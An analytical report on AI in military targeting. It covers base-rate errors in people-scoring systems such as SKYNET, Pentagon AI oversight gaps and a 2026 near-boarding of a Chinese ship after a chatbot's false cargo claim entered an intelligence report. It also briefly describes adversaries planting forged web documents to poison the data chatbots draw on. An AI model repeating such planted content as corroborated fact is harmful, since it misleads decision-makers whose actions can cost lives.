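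Sensors cannot answer the third question directly, because it depends on a person's status and conduct. The law of war generally protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it also protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them unable to fight. Software measures calls, movements and shapes, which people use as stand-ins for membership and conduct. For example, location data may show that a phone was near a fighters' compound on four Thursdays, and an analyst may infer that its owner is a fighter. Whether the military may attack him tonight is a legal judgment that also depends on what he is doing, who else is there and what the attack would achieve.

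Developers train a model to recognise fighters using examples of people labelled as fighters. These labels usually come from earlier intelligence judgments, so the model learns to find people who resemble those whom analysts suspected before. If the analysts often mistook traders for weapons smugglers, the model will probably repeat the mistake, and its errors will count as successes when it is tested against the same analysts' labels. This problem applies to any system that scores people for membership in an armed group, including Israel's Lavender.

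Identifying some objects nearly settles whether they may be attacked. An enemy missile launcher is a military object by its nature, although a commander still has to consider the civilians around it. A correct label is less helpful for a civilian truck, which may become a target because of what it carries, or a house, which may become one because of how the enemy uses it. Labels help least with people, because a model could identify a mechanic perfectly and still provide no reliable evidence that he may be attacked.

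Human analysts have also relied on proxies such as phone contacts and regular visits for decades, and their hunches can be as wrong as a model's scores. But an analyst can consider innocent reasons for a man's visits, such as repair work, and then look for evidence of them. A model that scores phone records can't take his job into account unless somebody has given it data about his work.

### Why most flags can be wrong

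A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 1,000,000 people, 1,000 of whom are fighters. Its classifier finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 people flagged, only about 8 percent are fighters.

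The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

$$P(\text{fighter} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.001}{0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083$$

The 0.001 is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. The 1 percent is the share of non-fighters who are wrongly flagged, and non-fighters outnumber fighters 999 to 1. People often overlook the base rate because "wrongly flags 1 percent" sounds as if 99 percent of the flags must be right. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This classifier puts about 99 percent of people in the correct group, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9 percent of people without finding any fighters.

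The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Case | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Classifier finds every fighter | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| A second, independent check with the original error rates | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| Agency watches only 10,000 people, including the 1,000 fighters | 900 | 90 | 91% |

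Reducing the false flags helps a good deal, while finding more of the fighters hardly helps. It also helps to start with a smaller group in which fighters are common, as an agency can when it has separate intelligence that a unit is based in a particular valley. The second check gives a large improvement only because the example assumes that it is independent of the first. If both classifiers used the same phone records, the second might repeat most of the first one's mistakes, and both could give the same mechanic a high score.

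The original list is still a good starting point for an investigation, because a person on it is more than 80 times as likely to be a fighter as a person chosen at random from the population. But it is far too unreliable to use as a list of targets. A team that could investigate 30 flagged people a day would need almost a year to check all 10,890, and under pressure its members might raise the threshold, shorten the checks or begin to trust the highest scores.

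The mistaken flags would also fall mainly on people whose data resembles a fighter's, such as drivers, traders, aid workers and relatives of fighters. In one of the best-known cases, an American programme of this kind flagged a journalist.

### SKYNET

SKYNET was an NSA programme that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by how closely they resembled al-Qaeda couriers. It became public in 2015, when The Intercept published slides from 2012 that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The slides are still useful because they gave error rates, which intelligence agencies seldom publish.

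The NSA used phone metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. From the records of about 55 million phone users, the software calculated more than 80 features, including travel between certain cities, overnight trips, how often a person swapped SIM cards or handsets, and whether the phone mostly received calls. These features combined pattern of life with link analysis. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, then scored each user based on how many trees classified the user as a courier. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features to classify the user.

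According to the slides, the model could find couriers with few false alarms "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that setting, one version wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other users, and a second, which also trained on phone numbers from earlier NSA reports, wrongly flagged 0.008 percent. Applied to 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false flags. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, the second version would find 500 of them, and roughly one in ten of its flags would be right.

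The slides named Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as a user with a very high score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet sources in armed groups. One slide described him as both a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and an employee of Al Jazeera. The model was designed to find people who travelled and communicated like couriers, and Zaidan did so as a reporter covering al-Qaeda. It therefore worked in a narrow sense, but treating this resemblance as membership was an error.

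Critics disputed even the stated error rates. The NSA knew of only seven couriers, and it reportedly trained the model on six and tested whether it could find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the method scientifically unsound in a 2016 Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup. Seven people are too few to represent all couriers, and a miss rate of "half" based on seven cases could easily have been far higher or lower in practice. The false alarm rate was less subject to chance because it was based on 100,000 users, but it assumed that none of them were couriers and that the rest of the country behaved the same way.

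The larger dispute was over whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score. The Ars Technica headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides described an attempt to find couriers and did not show that the scores were used to compile a list of people to kill. On the public evidence, Robbins has the better argument about SKYNET, because the slides don't establish how analysts used the scores or how much checking followed. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so phone records contributed to some American strikes, but his remark doesn't link SKYNET to any of them.

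### What is known about current systems

Recent official reports cover the Pentagon's oversight of these tools in more detail than how often the tools are wrong. The main one is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published on 14 October 2026. It examined ten AI projects, one from each of ten military and intelligence organisations, including work on automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that other projects process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

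Seven of the ten organisations told GAO that they would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Monitoring is especially important for tracking because the people in the data change their behaviour. Fighters switch phones after a raid and refugees fill a quiet road, so a model that worked in spring may be flagging the wrong people by autumn. If nobody compares its flags with what investigators later learn, its error rate could rise for months before anyone notices.

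Six organisations had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not. Finding risks can be a sign of careful testing, because an office that has tested a model in snow and seen it fail knows more than an office that has not looked for risks. It is more worrying that four organisations said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, six principles from 2021 on matters such as oversight and testing. GAO also found that most of the project teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that some projects were at an early stage.

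The ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO also ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before the war with Iran, although it updated the project descriptions until March 2026. Its findings on staffing are easier to interpret because they cover the whole department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing, but officials in the office concerned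 said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the faster pace in a January speech that KJZZ quotes, arguing that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may often be right about triage, since a flawed program that points an analyst to a hidden launcher can be better than a video nobody watches. His argument is much weaker for scoring people, where a small rise in the false positive rate can add thousands of names.

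In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said AI was helping the agency sort through millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* (2025). If the agency received two million detections a day and 1 percent were wrong, it would have 20,000 errors every day. Most would probably do no harm because nobody would act on them. The difficulty is making sure that someone properly checks the few detections that people do act on.

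As one safeguard, the NGA puts a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around any intelligence product that software makes without human involvement, Freedberg (2025) reports. Whitworth said commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know that no person had worked on it. The label is a good idea and takes little time to read, but it is only useful while it stays attached. If an analyst copies a machine-generated count of vehicles into her own report, the next reader may assume that a person did the counting.

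### Warning, defence and arrest

Much of this tracking never leads to a strike. Bredenkamp listed border security, action against drug organisations and monitoring ships in the Western Hemisphere among her agency's tasks, according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026). The agency also used a commercial analysis contract to check China's statement in late 2025 that debris had hit its space station, and confirmed it within hours.

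The Marshall Islands used the same methods to look for illegal fishing. The country has 181 square kilometres of land and about two million square kilometres of sea around it, far more than its patrol boats can search. ISS Tracker's *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* describes a 12-day campaign in which the country's fisheries authority combined satellite radar and optical images with AIS and other vessel-tracking data to find suspicious vessels sooner. It used software from Starboard Maritime Intelligence, a New Zealand company. If such a system flags an innocent boat, inspectors can go and check it, which uses fuel and takes some of the crew's time.

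Analysts can accept even more false alarms when the purpose is warning. If they see launchers leaving their sheds, a commander can move troops into shelters or ready the air defences before anyone is sure that an attack is coming. A false alarm may waste only an hour, but after many of them people may stop going to the shelters.

An arrest gives investigators a chance to correct some errors. Police who stop the mechanic can check his papers, look in his van and hear his explanation. If the case reaches court, a lawyer can challenge the phone records. A false match could still put him in a cell for weeks, or lead to much worse in some countries. But he is alive to dispute the evidence, and the agency can learn that its model mistakes mechanics for fighters.

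The purpose of a track can change after an agency has collected it. American forces long tracked suspected drug boats so that the Coast Guard could stop and search them. Since September 2025, American forces have also attacked boats they accused of carrying drugs, so similar tracking can now lead to a boarding or a strike. A boarding party can search the hold and question the crew, while a strike may destroy the cargo and kill the crew, who could have shown that the track was wrong.

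## What can go wrong when a chatbot helps write an intelligence report?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken this claim from a chatbot, and officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the planned boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

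### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The analyst, who worked for special operations command, started with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. When the analyst asked a chatbot about it, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (from intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They stopped the operation after officials read the report more closely and learned that a chatbot had supplied its main finding.

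This account rests on four unnamed sources, who all told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Only two sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and only two others said aircraft were already in the air, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii replied to CNN. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the story to the Department of War but quotes no statement from it. Because four people agreed on the outline, the incident probably happened roughly as CNN described it, but outsiders cannot tell whether all four had first-hand knowledge.

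CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, an AFP story carried by NDTV, notes that CNN also did not give the ship's destination, although some later articles name Iran. It is also not public what made officials take a second look. The system worked, though very late, if a routine review caught the error, but the next false report might get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to ask an awkward question.

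It is also unknown which chatbot the analyst used. It may have been a commercial product or a government one, and the Pentagon has agreements with several AI companies. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, he promised that staff could use it to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse video, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for research and formatting, but nobody has shown that the tool was GenAI.mil. Whether it was a commercial or government tool may not matter much. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with cosmetic changes.

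### How a guess comes to look like intelligence

A large language model produces text that is probable given its training and input. It can write a well-supported statement and a guess in the same confident prose. When the guess is false, people call it a hallucination.

As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a ship's manifest lists frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors. Factories use them to run pumps and conveyor belts, but some models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In an intercepted call, the shipper describes the load as "sensitive", meaning fragile. A web page links the shipper to a company that was once under sanctions. A chatbot given all three items and asked about nuclear cargo might answer, "The ship is carrying centrifuge components," which would be false even though all three items are true. The real error may have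 been of this kind, or the chatbot may have invented something in none of its sources.

The second use of AI made the mistake much more dangerous because the report format gave the claim more credibility than the analysis justified. If the analyst had forwarded the chat, an officer would have seen the question, the answer and that a chatbot had written it. Instead, the officer received a standard report, which, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out, is the kind of document that decision-makers are used to trusting. Officers seldom repeat an analyst's work. They take the layout, markings and usual phrasing as signs that a trained person has weighed the sources. This was a reasonable shortcut when only a trained person could produce such a document, and producing it took hours. AI can now supply the layout and phrasing in seconds, even if nobody has weighed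 the sources.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's border for machine-generated products might not have helped, because this report had a human author who asked the questions and sent out the result. The same is probably true of much of what analysts now write with AI.

People made every decision in this case, from circulating the report to launching the aircraft. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, contrasts the incident with one in 1983, when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly believed it was a false alarm and decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov knew that the alarm came from a machine, so he could ask whether the machine was wrong, whereas the commanders in 2026 apparently thought they were reading a colleague's judgment.

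### The step the analyst skipped

American intelligence agencies already had rules against this kind of failure. Congress demanded standards for written analysis after the agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Director of National Intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. Under the directive, analysts must describe how good their sources and methods are, explain how uncertain their judgments are and why, and consider alternative explanations. They must also separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and inferences.

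The directive defines even common words. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts state their confidence separately because it depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can judge an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment if it rests on one doubtful informant.

A report on the invented cargo that met these standards might state that the manifest lists 40 frequency converters of an unknown model. It would describe a nuclear purpose as unlikely, with low confidence because no source describes the equipment in detail, and give irrigation pumps as a more ordinary explanation. It would also note that the model number would probably settle the matter, so a commander who read the report would ask for that number before sending aircraft.

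In the real case, the analyst seems to have skipped the check on sources, which meant confirming that the manifest and the intercepts supported the chatbot's conclusion. Officials found the error once they looked closely, so the means of finding it were probably available from the start. The report also seems not to have made the chatbot's role clear, since officials had to discover it. The directive predates chatbots, but a chatbot that draws the main conclusion is part of the method, and readers need to know about it. It is not publicly known whether the analyst expressed any uncertainty or considered another explanation. It is also unclear whether this was a finished assessment, which the directive plainly covers, or a report passing on raw information, which falls under different rules.

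Language models could also weaken the standard on uncertainty by hiding disagreement. In 2011, President Obama's advisers studied much the same intelligence and gave him different estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay whose author imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. The figure looks more exact than any adviser's estimate, but the president would not see that they disagreed or which evidence each doubted.

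### Fifteen thousand supporting items

A chatbot can also mislead an analyst without inventing anything. Breaking Defense reported that US Central Command had hired Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, as its first adviser on artificial intelligence. Moore has since described a soldier who grows suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected to the military. The soldier, without testing the idea, asks an AI system for evidence that supports it. The system might return 15,000 supporting items within seconds, and the house could still be the wrong target.

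The example comes from an interview that Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news site, retold in Persian, crediting the Fars news agency. Both outlets have an interest in making American targeting look bad, so the wording may not be exactly Moore's. The figure of 15,000 items is only illustrative. The reasoning holds whoever put it forward, and the items present two separate problems.

The first problem is selection. Suppose the military holds a million records about the district, and 1.5 percent of them mention a black pickup, a late-night visit or something else that could seem suspicious. A search for evidence that supports the suspicion will return 15,000 items for this house and might return about as many for the house next door, because the number mostly reflects how much data the military has collected. The soldier could check this by running the same search on a few houses that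 nobody suspects, or by asking for evidence that this house is an ordinary home.

The second problem is that many of the items may have the same origin. Suppose an informant mentions the pickup once. His handler writes a report, three other offices cite it in their own reports, and a weekly summary mentions all four. The system now finds five items, but only one person has seen anything. Analysts call this false corroboration, or circular reporting.

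The difference it makes can be calculated. Let the odds that fighters use the house start at 1 to 99, and let $r$ be how many times more likely an item is to appear if they use it than if they don't. For independent items, the odds multiply:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

If each of five independent items has an $r$ of 3, the odds grow 243-fold and the probability rises from 1 percent to about 71 percent. If all five repeat the same informant, they count as one item, and the probability is only about 3 percent. An analyst who mistakes the second case for the first would believe the house is probably a military target when it almost certainly is not.

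People mistook copies of one source for separate evidence long before chatbots. The American judgment that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. AI makes this mistake easier because it collects the copies faster and can blend them into a summary that no longer shows where each one came from. AI may also add a new form of the mistake. The essay that HeadTopics summarises warns that the CIA, the State Department and the military services will probably use the same underlying models and overlapping data. If three agencies then reach the same conclusion about a ship, a president may treat what is really one judgment as three.

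An adversary can corrupt the data that a chatbot draws on. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that as armies come to rely on AI, their enemies will attack the information it learns from and analyses, using forged documents and synthetic images that AI makes easy to produce. Mixing secret and open sources makes the attack easier, because almost anyone can put a false shipping notice on the web. A government that wanted the United States to seize a rival's ship could plant the same story on 20 websites, and a chatbot could mistake the repetition for corroboration. Nothing public suggests that anyone did this in the case of the Chinese ship. Better models will not remove the danger, because a model can summarise a forged manifest perfectly and still pass on false information. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, expects engineers to eliminate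 hallucinations eventually but told a conference in October 2026 that bad data would always remain a problem, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*.

### The case for the tools, and the checks their defenders want

People also miss things that a machine could find. Before an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, human analysts had overlooked public information about the school. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Analysts also have less time than they used to. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said long-range weapons require accurate assessments on far shorter timelines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*.

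These are strong reasons to let AI search, but weaker ones to let it interpret the results, which is where the ship report went wrong. An analyst can open and read the documents a chatbot finds about a ship, but checking its conclusion about the cargo, like checking a written summary in Maven, takes much longer.

Some defenders of military AI say the analyst chose the wrong tool. In an article carried by The Western Journal, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that nobody had designed the chatbot for targeting and that staff need training in when not to use one. That is sensible, but the Pentagon offers chatbots to about three million people and advertises them for research and formatting documents, so many will reasonably assume they can use one as the analyst did. Tyler Saltsman recommends small military models that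 run without an internet connection, which his company, EdgeRunner, sells. Such models would be less exposed to planted web pages but could misread a manifest just as easily.

Other proposals concern the people involved. Alexander said the best way to detect errors is trained staff who stop and say, "Let me check that." Jen Sovada of the security company Claroty wants operators to have the authority to challenge AI recommendations and a disciplined process for validating them, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Jen Sovada on Human Oversight in Defense AI Adoption*. Moore, in the Iranian account, stresses that people should be able to inspect the chain of evidence and consult independent sources before the final decision. His proposal fits the ship case best. The report could have stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo and linked to the manifest entry. A second analyst who had not seen the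 chatbot's answer could then have read the entry and said what she thought the cargo was.

Sovada acknowledges that faster decisions leave less room for such checks. Some senior intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that the technology has put analysts under pressure to publish faster, and several sources said younger analysts are especially likely to trust the tools too much. U.S. intelligence agencies were warier in 2024, when they still thought of generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). A chatbot's ideas may be useful, but nobody should act on them without checking them first.

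ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence's CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* reports that Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, accepts that the workforce does not yet fully understand how to use AI and that the Army recently deployed one model in an unsuitable way. He argues that the Army has to keep deploying AI or it will not learn. This works when mistakes do little harm and other units hear about them. The ship incident could have had very serious consequences, and the public learned of it only months later, from a leak. Officials familiar with the systems also told CNN that different parts of the government follow different rules and have no single standard for checking AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One command could therefore require a second reader for every AI-assisted claim while another requires none, and an officer who receives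 reports from both may see no difference between them.

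## How much faster is targeting with AI, and what is the speed worth?

The American military was trying to shorten the kill chain long before it had Maven or chatbots. In February 2000, General John Jumper told a symposium that he wanted "single-digit minutes" between the order to point a sensor at a place and bombs hitting the target there, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The best case at the time was about 12 minutes.

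Minutes mattered in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi crews drove their Scud launchers into the open, fired and hid again before American aircraft could find them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). Some of the early progress came from better communications. Major General Daniel Leaf compared two training flights he joined after the Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots received spoken directions from one landmark to the next and took about ten minutes to find the target. F-16 pilots received the target's distance, direction and description over a data link and took less than a minute. Two flights prove little, but they suggest how much time a force can save in one step of targeting without AI.

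In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War and Transformation*, Jumper was already saying by 2002 that the Air Force dealt with urgent targets "in minutes, not hours or days". Admiral Brad Cooper claimed in 2026 that AI could turn hours or days into seconds. The two claims are hard to compare because the men may have been timing different things. Jumper's goal in 2000 ended with bombs on the target, but in the magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* his ten minutes ended when a shooter locked on. Cooper did not say where his seconds began or ended.

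### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about AI and targeting concerns staff size. Probasco reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, an 18th Airborne Corps cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people.

This comparison is hard to check because Probasco published no timings or error rates. "Matching" the 2003 cell could mean handling as many targets a day, handling each one as quickly, or both. The corps also fired at practice targets, which were not hidden among civilians.

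A staff of 2,000 looks too high for a single cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official tally of the air war, lists 1,966 staff in the entire air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. That headquarters ran a campaign of more than 41,000 flights, including those by tankers and transport aircraft. In 30 days, aircraft flew 156 missions against the most urgent targets, such as Iraqi leaders, and 686 against other dynamic targets, or about 28 a day. If the 2,000 refers to this headquarters, most of those people were probably doing other work. Maven may still have saved a great deal of labour, but probably less than 99 percent.

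The two staffs also had different jobs. The corps mainly directs artillery and missiles, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes planning air strikes as significantly more complex. The paper and CSIS both repeat the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, but neither adds new measurements.

Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, even if they did nothing else. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, suggests that Cooper's remark about seconds seemingly confirmed that the military had reached this goal, but the remark doesn't support that because he gave no hourly rate.

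### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which draws on official fact sheets and statements. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of targets struck depends on aircraft, weapons and prepared targets as well as on software.

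If Maven brought a tenfold increase, the United States could strike only about 100 targets a day before it. But on 21 March 2003, American and allied aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties over Iraq, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected to hit "several hundred targets" in the coming hours, according to a Military.com post, *shock and awe begins* (2003). The tenfold claim is more plausible if it refers to how many new targets a staff of a given size can process. In Katrina Manson's book on Maven, an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a further fivefold increase in speed. The official's agency has a stake in Maven's success, and CSIS reports no measurements behind the claim.

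The first day of an air war is also a poor test of how fast a staff can find targets, because planners choose many of them beforehand. After the fast opening in Iraq, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, said his forces had prepared more before the war "than perhaps some people realize" (Newman, in *The Iraqi File*). The Pentagon has not published how many of the first 1,000 targets in Iran were ready in advance, but the later strike rate gives some indication. The table lists the first-day figure, Cooper's total after nearly 100 hours, and the totals in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and its fact sheet for the first 29 days.

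| Period | Targets struck (approximate) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 13 | 4,000 | 440 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |

The rate on the first day was more than twice the average in any later period. A stock of prepared targets could explain this, although crews and aircraft also need rest after a surge. Striking more than 300 targets a day for four weeks may be better evidence of how fast the targeting staff worked, since they presumably had to find or recheck many of those targets during the war. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would still need to compare similar headquarters with and without the software, or measure how long each target spent at each step.

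### Stanley's declaration

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a more specific claim in a sworn declaration on 15 June 2026. He wrote that Maven workflows had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 different targets in four days. The Debrief reports that he said this showed the efficiency made possible by the "Grok Gov Model", a government version of the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

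Stanley submitted the statement to defend an xAI data centre in a lawsuit that seeks to shut down the gas turbines powering it, and he argued that any disruption would threaten national security (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). The Justice Department made a similar argument (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit*). Stanley therefore had a reason to make Grok sound important. The totals are probably right, since he swore to them and they match earlier figures, but "enabled" could cover anything from choosing targets to planning fuel deliveries. The filing does not specify what Grok did (IBTimes UK, *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran*).

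Cooper had given nearly the same numbers in March for the whole American campaign. Less than 100 hours into the war, he said that American forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, Israel National News reported. Stanley therefore seems to have credited the software with every strike in those four days, including any on targets that planners had picked months earlier. It is also unclear how much of the work Grok did, because The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude with Maven to plan the attacks.

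The total, about 500 munitions a day, is also not unusually high. In 2003, American and allied forces used about 29,200 bombs and missiles in 30 days, or roughly 970 a day, without Maven. They also had more than 700 fighter aircraft, compared with the 200 that Cooper listed for Iran, and a larger air force can drop more bombs whatever software its headquarters uses.

### Eighty-six seconds per decision

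Dan Summers, writing in War on the Rocks, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and concludes that there were roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The division is correct, but it assumes that the military made one decision at a time and made all of them that day. If several teams work in parallel, the average time is:

$$\text{minutes per decision} = \frac{\text{teams on duty} \times 1{,}440}{\text{decisions in 24 hours}}$$

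Twenty teams working around the clock could spend about 29 minutes on each decision. If planners had approved 600 of the 1,000 targets before the war, the same teams would have 72 minutes for each of the other 400. But four teams reviewing 2,000 proposals and rejecting half would have less than three minutes per proposal.

The real figure could be anywhere in this range or outside it, because the Pentagon has not published how many people could approve strikes, how many proposals they saw or how many targets they had approved in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He may well be right, but he gives no number. An average would also hide large differences, since a team might spend two minutes on a radar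 in the desert and two hours on a command post next to a hospital. Maven's records might show how long each proposal was open on a reviewer's screen, which would be much better evidence than dividing strikes by hours.

### When review becomes the slowest step

Faster preparation can put pressure on the reviewer even if she starts with plenty of time. Suppose staff need 230 minutes to prepare a proposed target and an officer needs 10 minutes to review it, and software then cuts preparation to 2 minutes. The table also shows two ways the headquarters could change the review afterwards.

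| Case | Preparation | Review | Total | Review as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 230 min | 10 min | 240 min | 4% |
| With the software | 2 min | 10 min | 12 min | 83% |
| With the software and a rushed review | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min | 50% |
| With the software and a longer review | 2 min | 60 min | 62 min | 97% |

Preparation is now 115 times faster, but the whole process is only 20 times faster because the officer's review still takes ten minutes. The total is now twelve minutes, so a missile launcher that drives away in eleven would still escape. When the process took four hours, nobody had much reason to hurry the officer. Now her review is most of the delay, and a commander who wants to go faster has little else to shorten.

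The number of proposals adds to the pressure. Without the software, one officer could keep up with 23 teams, each finishing a proposal about every four hours. With it, one team can finish 30 an hour, but she can still review only six. After an eight-hour shift, 192 proposals would be waiting. The headquarters could bring in four more officers, send her only the most important proposals or let the unreviewed ones wait. It could also ask her to spend two minutes on each proposal instead of ten, which requires no extra staff and makes the strike figures look better.

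Approval was sometimes the slowest step before AI, too. During the Kosovo war, when more than a dozen countries had a say in possible targets, approving one took 14 days on average, according to *Compressing the Kill Chain*. Leaf wanted commanders to settle as much as possible before aircraft took off, including the rules on when pilots could attack. Deciding early saves time without rushing anyone, but the decision cannot take account of later changes, such as a family moving into the building.

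A careful review doesn't always delay a strike. As Leaf pointed out, no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. The headquarters can send the aircraft as soon as it receives the proposal, which the officer can review during the flight. Her ten-minute review then adds no delay, and she could take ten minutes more. Review delays the attack only when a weapon is already within range or the target is about to disappear. For other targets, the headquarters could give her a full hour and still finish in about a quarter of the original time.

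### When minutes matter

The value of a faster decision depends mainly on how long the target will stay where it is. Speed matters more against a launcher, which may be gone in minutes, than against a bridge. CENTCOM's list of target types in Iran includes command centres, headquarters buildings and intelligence sites, which are fixed, though the people and equipment inside can move. For these targets, software helps mainly by increasing the number of strikes a force can prepare at once. A force that can prepare hundreds may hit the sites before the enemy can empty them.

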